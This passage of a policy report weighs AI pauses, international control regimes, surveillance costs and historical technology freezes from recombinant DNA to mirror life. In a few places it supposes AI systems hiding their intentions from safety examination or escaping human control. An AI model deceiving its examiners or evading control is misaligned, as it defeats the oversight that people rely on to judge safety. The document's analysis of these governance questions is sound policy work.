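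Lawmakers would benefit too, because a law passed during a freeze would apply to roughly the systems its drafters had in mind. But governments would have to use the time. Existing AI systems would also remain in use and still pose some danger, as Gan's model assumes.

So Belrose's objection is strong against a long freeze on weak models and much weaker against a freeze of a year or two now. Each extra year would probably help less as researchers ran out of things to learn from the models they had.

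### Pause now or at the last moment?

Many people who want an eventual pause in AI think it is too early for one now. They expect later models to be more useful for safety research, and they doubt that current ones are dangerous enough to justify one. Some also think the public will tolerate only one pause, or will turn against AI safety if a pause seems to have been unnecessary.

Katja Grace rejected all of these reasons in 2026. She argued that nobody can stop AI at a precisely chosen moment, because development continues while a halt is being organised. She also argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous the newest models are, so people may not be sure until very late. She thought a first pause would make a second one easier, because governments would already have the systems in place and a public that feels powerless over AI would have seen that its institutions can stop it.

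Gan's scenario shows how little time there might be to organise a last-minute pause. AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Progress accelerates, so the second half of the improvement takes only the last three months, which Gan assumes carry three quarters of the danger. If a government needed six months to organise a halt, it would have to start by month nine to stop development at the halfway point. Gan's equations imply that AI would have made less than a fifth of the total improvement by month nine, so the case for stopping might still look weak.

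Governments can sometimes act faster than that. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). But that restricted sales, not training, and a halt that included China would need negotiation and inspections.

Grace's claim that practice makes a second pause easier is more doubtful. Pandemic restrictions gave governments experience and equipment, but also created organised opposition to imposing restrictions again. A freeze on training would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown, so it might provoke less anger, unless it caused a financial crash.

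A comment on *AI pause can be the best course of action*, written before GPT-5 came out, predicted that pausing could become "a laughing stock" if people campaigned for a pause and OpenAI then released GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 without disaster. The first two models have come out without a catastrophe, and support for a pause has grown. But this is evidence only about failed campaigns, and an actual pause that cost billions and seemed pointless might still discredit the idea.

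Choosing whether to pause now or later is hardest for a country or company acting alone, because it can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic describes leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States used up its lead on a pause in 2026, it would have none left for a more dangerous moment. A shared freeze would mostly remove this reason for waiting, because it would not use up anyone's lead.

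In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he prefers to slow down. Lifland would have the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Irving makes a similar proposal for a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). The company would resume training if others did not join its pause.

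These plans would give up part of a lead to learn whether rivals will cooperate, which is useful to know early. That makes a short, conditional pause easier to defend now than an open-ended one. It would still need a deadline for judging the response, because rivals have a strong incentive to prolong talks while they catch up.

### Would a temporary freeze become permanent?

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. It defined such a pause as legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten extra years and have no fixed end date. A government might pass an indefinite ban deliberately or keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did with its three-month suspension of some nuclear power in 2011. Or it might set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

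Barnett thinks a freeze would naturally be extended if developers had to prove that a system was safe. He doubts that anyone could provide such proof within six months, or perhaps even within decades, because an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Each extension would also enlarge the overhang, making officials even more reluctant to end the freeze. In the example with chip stocks doubling every year, the jump when the freeze ends grows from 42-fold after three years to about 1,700-fold after six.

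Some supporters would not see a long freeze as a failure. MIRI's researchers expect that their proposed freeze might need to last decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a moratorium once people have "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and allowing more kinds of AI as understanding improves. Relaxing the freeze gradually would help with both the overhang and the problem of proof. But officials would still have to decide how much confidence was enough, and anyone who wanted a permanent ban could keep asking for more.

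A newer argument is that investors could end AI development even if officials were willing to restart it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, a pseudonym, 2026) credits recent progress to rising investment and to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. It argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", in which funding dries up and only Moore's law still drives progress. Its example of how easily investors panic is the crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, when share prices fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

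Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware alone would raise effective compute 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, progress that ordinarily takes one year would take roughly six. That would be a very long delay for anyone hoping for a cure, but it would not be permanent. Better algorithms would shorten it if someone still funded the research.

The evidence about investors is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced the six-week delay and a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, according to Parekh. But this is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a ban lasting years, because the delay was brief and the company plans to continue. Investors would probably respond differently if they could not tell when, or whether, they would get their money back.

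The warnings about lost investment and overhang are also in tension. If investors leave, companies buy fewer chips, so the jump when the freeze ends is smaller. If companies keep stockpiling chips, someone is still funding them, and restarting should be fairly easy. A freeze could cause some of each problem, but critics cannot assume the worst version of both.

Grace's reply that people would not forget such a valuable technology is a good answer to wolajacy, because investors who abandon a profitable technology can return to it. It does not answer Barnett, who fears a legal ban. Grace also questions why the present generation should make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision for itself, as if later generations would be less able to choose. But later generations can choose freely only if the freeze is easy to end, for example because it expires unless lawmakers vote to extend it.

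### What evidence would help?

Several of these disagreements depend on things that people could observe, some of them before any large freeze begins.

| Question | Evidence for a freeze | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does a restart bring a jump? | Developers resume at their old pace after a delay | They quickly make up most of the lost time |
| Can safety research progress on existing models? | Methods developed on one generation still work on the next | The methods keep failing, and only newer models reveal why |
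| Is it safe to wait before pausing? | Halts take many months to organise | Governments can stop training within days of a clear warning |
| Would a freeze end? | Temporary AI restrictions expire on time and investors return | Officials keep renewing them, or funding stays low after they end |

Anthropic's delay is an early test of the first question. If the company resumes pretraining in January 2027 and its next models arrive almost when forecasters had expected them, Lifland's estimate will look about right. In that case, halting pretraining for a few weeks would give time for security work but hardly slow AI down, and a freeze meant to slow it more would have to cover research as well.

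## What is the case for full control, and what are its dangers?

A freeze that covered research would require someone to monitor researchers and someone to decide what could restart when it ended. A full-control policy gives both jobs to one authority. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for such powers before ChatGPT existed, and it is about dangerous technology in general.

### The urn of inventions

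Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

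Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and a few people would have used the bomb.

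The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants to prevent.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
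- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
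| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Atomic bombs that anyone can make | Near-perfect policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from doing slight harm, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
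| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even cooperative, well-meaning people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

Bostrom gives a race to superintelligence as a possible Type 2a case, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A model that helped anyone make a deadly virus would instead be Type 1, and a superintelligence that every expert wrongly believed to be safe would be Type 0. These cases call for different kinds of control, so an argument for controlling one AI danger may not justify the powers needed for another.

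### What Bostrom examines and what he recommends

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance. He rejects halting all technological development as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours avoiding especially dangerous research and developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones, but expects this mostly to gain time.

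Changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, so devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one willing person to many thousands. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which would prevent disaster in about a tenth of cases if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and in about a twentieth if it covers six.

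Policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which would be at least 8,000 people today. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9% of the attempts, eight would succeed. If a single success could devastate civilisation, the police would have to stop every attempt, and a 90% chance of doing so would require them to miss no more than one in 76,000.

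Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI would flag suspicious behaviour to human officers, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

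Policing inside each country would not be enough if one country refused to do it, or if governments were the danger. Bostrom therefore adds an institution that could make every country comply on matters where failure would be devastating. He warns that better domestic surveillance might make Type 2a dangers worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

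Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes. He does not present these powers as a plan, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of their benefits and dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

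His practical suggestions are much smaller. He would start with fields where a black ball seems most likely, for example by tracking biotechnology equipment, screening staff in certain laboratories and checking who buys sensitive supplies. But he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and that fundamental changes to policing and governance may be the only general protection.

### Two designs for controlling AI

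In the first design, an international authority monitors AI development everywhere and decides what may proceed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* lists several calls for international control made in 2023. Yoshua Bengio wanted a "humanity defense organization", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported an international body for AI. An earlier proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put atomic energy under international control.

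In the second design, one country builds the most powerful AI and uses it to control development everywhere else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the American version the US National Project and traces it to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. According to Carlsmith, Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority while blocking rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

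| | International authority | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds advanced AI | Approved national projects, one shared project or nobody | One government, perhaps with allies |
| What it must see | Large chip clusters and their use in every member country, including the strongest | The same things abroad, often without permission, and how close rivals are |
| What it must forbid | Unapproved training, and probably some research | Any foreign or private project that could threaten its lead |
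| How it enforces this | Inspections, sanctions and its members' armed forces | Chip controls, sabotage and military superiority |

Bostrom's hypothesis does not support either design over the other. He notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to be so dominant that it could impose safety measures on everyone in an emergency. Such measures could prevent devastation even if they were not legitimate.

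A national project faces a longer list of problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven: keeping the lead, keeping advanced AI from terrorists, avoiding war, overcoming technical limits, keeping control of the AI, turning the lead into decisive power, and preventing a power grab at home. If the project had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, it would have only a 21% chance of solving all seven. In reality the chances are linked, because a government with a long lead would find several of these problems easier. But the fastest way to gain a lead is often to spend less time on safety.

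### Why approval takes more central power than a ban

Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs only need to know whether one is happening, but to approve a run they need to know how the developer will build the system and why it should be safe. That can mean seeing the developer's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith calls these two tasks red-lighting and green-lighting.

He thinks one country can do both without centralising AI development. Companies would go on competing, but would show their safety cases to a neutral regulator, which would keep their secrets. The US Federal Aviation Administration already certifies aircraft built by competing companies.

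Rival countries have no neutral regulator. Suppose the United States asked an international body to approve a new model, and some of the staff were Chinese or might be working for China. American officials would expect the design to leak immediately. If they also suspected that China had a secret project running on hidden chips, they would expect every approval to speed up that project. A faster secret project would shorten the time that limits on everyone else could last.

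Countries could avoid this problem by sharing all their methods, but then the leader would lose its advantage, and separate projects would have less reason to stay separate. Or a dominant country could approve its own work and forbid everyone else's. Both solutions concentrate power. A pure ban requires neither, but it provides no way to allow safe systems.

Carlsmith thinks a policy with no plan for approval is a mistake, partly because he doubts a ban could last for decades. He hopes AI could help verify safety cases without revealing secrets. For example, an AI evaluator might inspect a design and report only whether it passed. But both countries would have to trust the evaluator, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

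This problem weakens the common assumption that controlled development is a moderate compromise between a freeze and a race. Enforcing a simple halt internationally may require a less powerful authority than running a system that approves some projects.

### How much surveillance would control require?

Max Hodak's warning about a surveillance state, which Constantin reported, was a reply to Dan Hendrycks's proposal to pause only the biggest training runs. Those runs currently need data centres too large to hide, so inspectors could enforce the pause for a while without watching ordinary people.

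David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, supports a pause enforced in this way. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that people can stop AI but need to target the chips. Measuring a data centre's power use is far less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags, because it reveals nothing about what any particular person says or reads.

Surveillance becomes more intrusive when inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors can check a power station without asking its customers what they use the electricity for. AI chips do many kinds of work for many customers, and inspectors may be able to tell from the work itself whether somebody is breaking the rules. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, inspectors would rerun samples of that work. Technical safeguards could hide some private data, but the harder it is to tell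 dangerous uses from ordinary ones, the more ordinary uses inspectors have to examine.

Checking for forbidden research would be even more intrusive. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on better algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself" and much worse than monitoring chips. He expects controls on compute alone could remain effective for at least a few years.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI pause regs look risky* (2026) that such controls would have to keep expanding. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. As powerful AI gets cheaper, more companies and countries can make, buy or rent it, so a regulator has to watch more of them to control the same level of ability.

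Hanson's figure measures the cost of using AI, which may fall faster than the cost of building it. For example, companies can use an expensive model to train a cheap one that answers the same questions. Genewein and colleagues use yearly factors of 3 for better algorithms and 1.5 for better hardware, which imply that the cost of training a system of fixed ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. The table applies different rates to a system that costs $1 billion today.

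| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (Hanson's low figure) | $333 million | $37 million | $4.1 million |
| 4.5-fold (Genewein and colleagues' factors) | $222 million | $11 million | $540,000 |
| Tenfold (Hanson's central figure) | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Thirtyfold (Hanson's high figure) | $33 million | $37,000 | $41 |

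Only large companies and governments can spend $1 billion on one system, but many organisations can spend $540,000. In Bostrom's terms, the danger would be turning from Type 2a, which involves a few powerful actors, into Type 1. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a limit on the largest training runs in its first years, but much stronger if the limit has to hold for decades.

### A scope that grows

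Hanson expects a regulator's powers to expand for other reasons besides cheaper AI. He sees no clear line between AI and other software. Today's leading systems have a distinctive structure, but other structures may work too, and a rule broad enough to cover them all could cover most software. He adds that regulatory agencies often widen their scope even when neither the technology nor public opinion has changed.

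Some proposals would regulate only the most powerful systems of the day and relax the rules for older ones. Hanson thinks this might work if more powerful AI could keep less powerful AI in check. But if the rules held back the leaders, followers would catch up, and the number of organisations at the regulated level would keep growing.

Hanson also argues that regulation works best when it deals with specific harms and a stable technology, and that AI offers neither. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a specific harm, which weakens that part of his argument, but the technology is still not stable. He concedes that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so his argument depends on how likely AI is to escape human control and how much harm it would do.

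Lawmakers could limit the growth of the regulator's powers by defining them narrowly and requiring a vote to extend them, but this would leave gaps in enforcement as AI got cheaper. A government that wanted to hold AI below a fixed level of ability for decades would have to loosen its original limits on surveillance or accept less safety.

### Does it take a world government?

Hanson thinks a global system would in effect need a world government, because it would have to force countries to comply. Existing global regulators can do little more than criticise or encourage.

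The usual reply is that countries control nuclear materials without a world government. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for controlling AI, notes that they do so through separate treaties, including the 1956 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the 1991 START agreement on American and Soviet weapons. Each covers a particular set of activities and leaves governments free to do almost everything else.

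This shows that countries can accept intrusive inspections without giving up their independence, but such a system may not be strict enough for superintelligence. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom treats the failure to get rid of them as evidence of how badly countries solve shared problems. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that let nine countries build one would have failed. Nuclear bombs have also remained difficult to make for eighty years, so the inspectors' task has been fairly stable.

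A few treaties between the countries with the most chips might be enough for a temporary halt, but a permanent system covering every country would need something closer to the authority Hanson fears.

### One authority, one mistake

An authority could also do great harm through ordinary error. If it approved a dangerous system or banned a useful safety method, there would be no independent regulator whose different choice could reveal the mistake.

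Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objects to leaving such decisions to a few officials. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026) summarises his view that society is an "information processing system", in which everyone helps work out how to handle each new AI capability. Officials know only a small part of what everyone learns, and cannot handle the full variety of situations that arise. Ball particularly fears a future in which intelligence agencies test models the public has never heard of against secret standards. He works for OpenAI, which such an authority would regulate, but the argument does not depend on that.

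The argument is strongest for mistakes that people can survive. When different places try different rules for AI in medicine, for example, each can copy what works elsewhere. But if any one project could kill everyone, each added project raises the total risk. Ten independent projects, each with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, have an 18% chance of at least one. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 18%, which might be achievable if it no longer had to race.

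The two kinds of mistake therefore need different institutions. A central authority makes the most sense for the few systems that could cause an irreversible disaster. Giving it power over other AI systems would prevent people from learning by trying different rules, and would add little safety.

### Capture and lock-in

A faction might also take over the authority. Bostrom calls a world government a possible "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or special interest that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative. Surveillance would help the new rulers find and stop their opponents.

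A simple model shows why the ability to remove a regime matters so much. Let c be the yearly chance that a faction captures the authority, and r the yearly chance that people remove the faction once it is in power. In the long run, the share of time that the authority spends under a faction is

c/(c + r)

If c is 1% and r is 10%, this is about 9%. If better surveillance cuts r to 1%, the figure rises to 50%. If nobody can ever remove the faction, r is zero and the authority is eventually captured for good. The chance of this happening is 39% within 50 years and 63% within a century. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a lower risk of capture does not make up for losing the ability to reverse it. Even at a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of permanent capture within a century would be nearly 10%.

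Building these powers without using them carries some of the same risk. Bostrom considers this option because a discovery might give governments only hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future government could simply switch the system on. He suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might still reduce the danger overall, if it prevented a government from building a worse one in a panic. That depends on whether the government is trustworthy, so a country whose courts and elections are already weakening is a bad place to build such a system.

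Designers could split the authority's powers. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use the system, and officials see only the information they need. Carlsmith suggests separate oversight bodies, transparency rules and powers that expire unless someone renews them. If a faction controlled each of three bodies 9% of the time, independently of the others, it would control all three at once less than 0.1% of the time.

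But requiring all three to agree makes the system slower. If each wrongly blocked action in 5% of emergencies, the system would fail to act in about 14%. And the bodies might not be independent, because a war or coup could put all of them under the same people's control.

Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. An authority with no term limit could maintain the kind of ban described in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* after the original reason for it had disappeared.

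### Would uncontrolled AI concentrate power more?

Supporters of control reply that AI could concentrate power even without a central authority. A company or government far ahead in AI might gain enormous economic and military power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government that used AI for these jobs would need far fewer people to cooperate, so it would be harder to remove.

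Carlsmith accepts that ordinary AI development carries this risk, and that restraint could give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even a government that did not fear losing control of AI might join an agreement to stop a rival from becoming dominant. But he notes that time does not reliably help, because the distribution of power can easily get worse during a pause, whereas safety research seldom goes backwards.

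*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares these dangers under four approaches. "Light touch" means continued private development with little regulation.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
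| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgments by MIRI researchers who favour a halt, so their low ratings for it are unsurprising. Their lock-in ratings are more informative, because they rate their own proposal the same as a light-touch approach. They claim only that international control would be no more likely to lead to tyranny than leaving companies to compete, not that it would protect people from tyranny.

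They rate the risk of lock-in as high only for the national project. Its leaders would own the most powerful AI and decide who else could build it, so outsiders could do little to resist them. Carlsmith has a similar worry, especially about plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance by one country or coalition, even a democratic one. A regulator that can stop AI projects but has no advanced AI or army of its own would be easier to resist, though it would also find it harder to stop a powerful country from cheating.

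## What happened when other technologies were frozen or tightly controlled?

Governments and scientists have tried to limit other dangerous technologies with freezes, treaties and central control. The table compares six attempts, five in biology and one in nuclear physics.

| Technology | What people tried to stop | Who could defect | How anyone checked | What happened | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
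| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | A small number of specialist laboratories | Colleagues, journals and funders | Graded safety rules replaced the halt | Months of delay, then years of strict rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US funding for work that could make three viruses more dangerous | Foreign and privately funded laboratories | Grant reviews | Case-by-case review, then a wider funding ban in 2026 | Delayed research on infectious diseases |
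| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Well-equipped fertility clinics | National laws and publicity | Mostly held, with one known violator | Few couples lack an alternative |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1946 | New nuclear powers | Governments | Inspectors who track uranium and plutonium | The first plan failed, and a later treaty slowed the spread | Unequal rules, and wars over suspected cheating |
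| Biological weapons, since 1972 | Developing, making and stockpiling them | Governments, and increasingly small groups | No inspectors | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Honest countries faced a secret arsenal |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Creating mirror-image organisms | Almost nobody yet | Funders | Undecided | Possibly some useful chemistry |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg, who had already shelved such an experiment, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new abilities to make toxins or resist antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal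 viruses.

The letter also called for an international meeting, so the halt had a date for review. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen.

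*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) states that the moratorium "has been universally observed", and no violation of it has come to light. But the rules that followed were broken in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results. By then the work had obvious commercial value, which it had mostly lacked in 1974.

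### Gain-of-function research

Virologists sometimes give a virus new abilities, for example to learn which mutations might start a pandemic. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals one at a time. Laboratories abroad could carry on, and the government asked privately funded American researchers to pause too but did not require it.

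That freeze seemed to give way to rules, as the one at Asilomar did, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. In July 2026 the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned it into a ban on federal funding. The new policy replaced frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. The earlier rules mostly listed particular pathogens, while the new policy covers research on any biological agent if the work could have one of seven results, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society.

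Compliance depends largely on self-reporting. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they answer no. Anyone who fails to report a dangerous result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and it generally allows researchers to design dangerous organisms on a computer.

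The wider rule also covers work that few people fear. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safer facilities than risk losing research on detecting and treating disease. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy, and the suspension continues at least until they do.

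Nobody knows whether the first pause prevented an accident. It shows that a government can end a temporary freeze on dangerous research, and that people still disagree about the research afterward.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make the children resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

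A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, a few with possible exceptions, and that none clearly permitted them. According to Stanford FSI's *The Possible Peril of Engineered 'Mirror Life'*, Stanford law professor Henry Greely thinks the guidance from expert bodies has largely held. Countries did this without a dedicated treaty or inspectors. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites human gene editing as a technology that countries have barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive.

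*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that sustained restraint of almost any kind implies international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. Edited babies are an exception, because a state that held back gave up little. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening embryos and choosing an unaffected one, and any national advantage from editing would take a generation to appear.

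He also wanted scientific credit, which he could get only by revealing what he had done. A clinic that kept its work secret might not have been caught. Demand for embryo editing could also grow. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe.

### Nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was close to a full-control policy. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards, and no country could have vetoed a violator's punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls later. It rejected the plan and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

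*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from this failure. Boudreaux, one of those scholars, argues that rivals will never see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. China raised a similar complaint in 2026 about Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown. More hopefully, the review also finds that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical plans politically possible.

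The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The others agreed not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament. Inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce without large plants. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, nine countries have them.

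The treaty was only part of the reason, because West Germany, Japan and other rich countries that could have built a bomb had American protection instead. The system also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. False alarms also did harm, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over banned weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended.

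### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has 189 member countries, but it has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Inspection would be difficult because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama notes in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* that dangerous biology, unlike nuclear weapons, "doesn't take large-scale labs".

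The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

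Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was also secretly developing biological weapons. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Joe Carlsmith worries about governments racing because they wrongly expect their rivals to race, and there is at least one precedent for this. Inspections might have corrected the Soviet mistake and exposed the Soviet cheating. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would put secrets at risk without catching violators.

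The ban still did some good, since most countries have apparently never tried to build these weapons. But it worked best with governments that didn't want the weapons. President Nixon gave them up partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, and a bacterium built entirely from them would be mirror life. Immune systems, predators and many medicines depend on molecules that fit the normal forms, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

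Mirror life does not exist, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it 10 to 30 years away. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating it. Several of them had once pursued that goal, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). No group is known to be trying to create it now.

Formal restrictions on mirror organisms are still limited. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating them but does not stop private work, and Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against creating them. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, while the UK's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

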